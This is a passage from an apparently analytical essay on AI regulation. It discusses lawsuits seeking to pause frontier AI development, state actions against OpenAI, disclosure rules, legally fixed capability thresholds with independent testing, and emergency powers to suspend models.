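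A warning about a whole technology is weak evidence about a particular model, though. In 2025 Amodei put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at 1 in 4, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, but that isn't the chance that Anthropic's next model causes a disaster. The judge would also need a way to decide whether one system is more capable than another, and an order against five companies would leave their competitors free to continue.

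The nonprofits recognise some of these problems. Phil Aroneanu, who runs the Irreplaceable Education Fund, said a pause must define which work has to stop and how officials would verify that it has stopped, according to UA.News' *US lawsuit seeks to halt development of new AI models*. Aroneanu thinks this requires government inspections, which a legislature could set up much more easily than a court.

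Some states have made narrower requests. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states want to stop the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. After Florida's filing, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The lawsuit may have contributed to the pause, but OpenAI was also dealing with the aftermath of the attack on Hugging Face.

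### Adding limits to a disclosure rule

Neither audits nor liability for false statements would change anything in the worked example, because the firm has honestly described a legal practice. If the penalty for false statements were larger than SB 53's, companies might disclose more accurately, but they might also disclose less.

Both become more useful once the law sets a minimum standard. Americans for Responsible Innovation suggests regulators could base such standards on the best practices that emerge from companies' own commitments. This partly answers the objection that regulators don't know what to require, since at least one company would already have shown that a practice is feasible. The practice could still be inadequate, and companies might promise less if they thought a regulator would make their promises compulsory.

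Bommasani and colleagues cite building codes as evidence that an industry can thrive under very detailed standards. But those codes improved through a lot of trial and error, which is a poor method when harms are irreversible. Their other example, pesticides, is a better model for AI. Regulators assess studies of a pesticide's toxicity and re-evaluate it as the science changes. They can also grant conditional registrations and emergency exemptions, which gives them options between a free market and a permanent ban.

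A law could similarly set a public threshold for a dangerous capability in advance. A developer whose model stayed below the threshold would only have to publish its test results. If the model exceeded it, the developer couldn't release the model or use it for its own research until an outside evaluator confirmed that the safeguards worked.

Some developers have set their own thresholds like this. Anthropic's framework required stronger safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic added these safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. Google has an early-warning level below its threshold for help with cyberattacks, and reported that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had passed the warning level. A warning level gives a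 developer, or a regulator, time to prepare before a later model crosses the threshold.

Setting a threshold in law prevents a company from rewriting it, as DeepMind did when it removed a number from one of its own thresholds. The weak point is testing, because a developer that has to stop after a bad result has even more reason to avoid finding one than a developer that only has to publish it. The law would therefore have to require the tests and require someone independent to run or check them.

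It would also have to treat an unclear result as a reason to wait, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. Otherwise, developers would gain by running weak tests. Waiting would delay some harmless models, but with the figures in the worked example, giving up $50 million is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the disaster by more than 1 in 20,000.

Some dangers will appear only after a model is in use, so officials need an emergency power as well as a threshold. LawAI, a legal research group, considers companies' voluntary reports insufficient and wants compulsory incident reports, powers to investigate, and a government that is ready to respond. The June order shows why a legislature should define the emergency power before anyone needs it. A statute could let officials suspend a model within hours, but require them to publish the order and as much of their reasoning as is safe. It could also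 give the developer a quick appeal and end the suspension after a few weeks unless officials justified renewing it.
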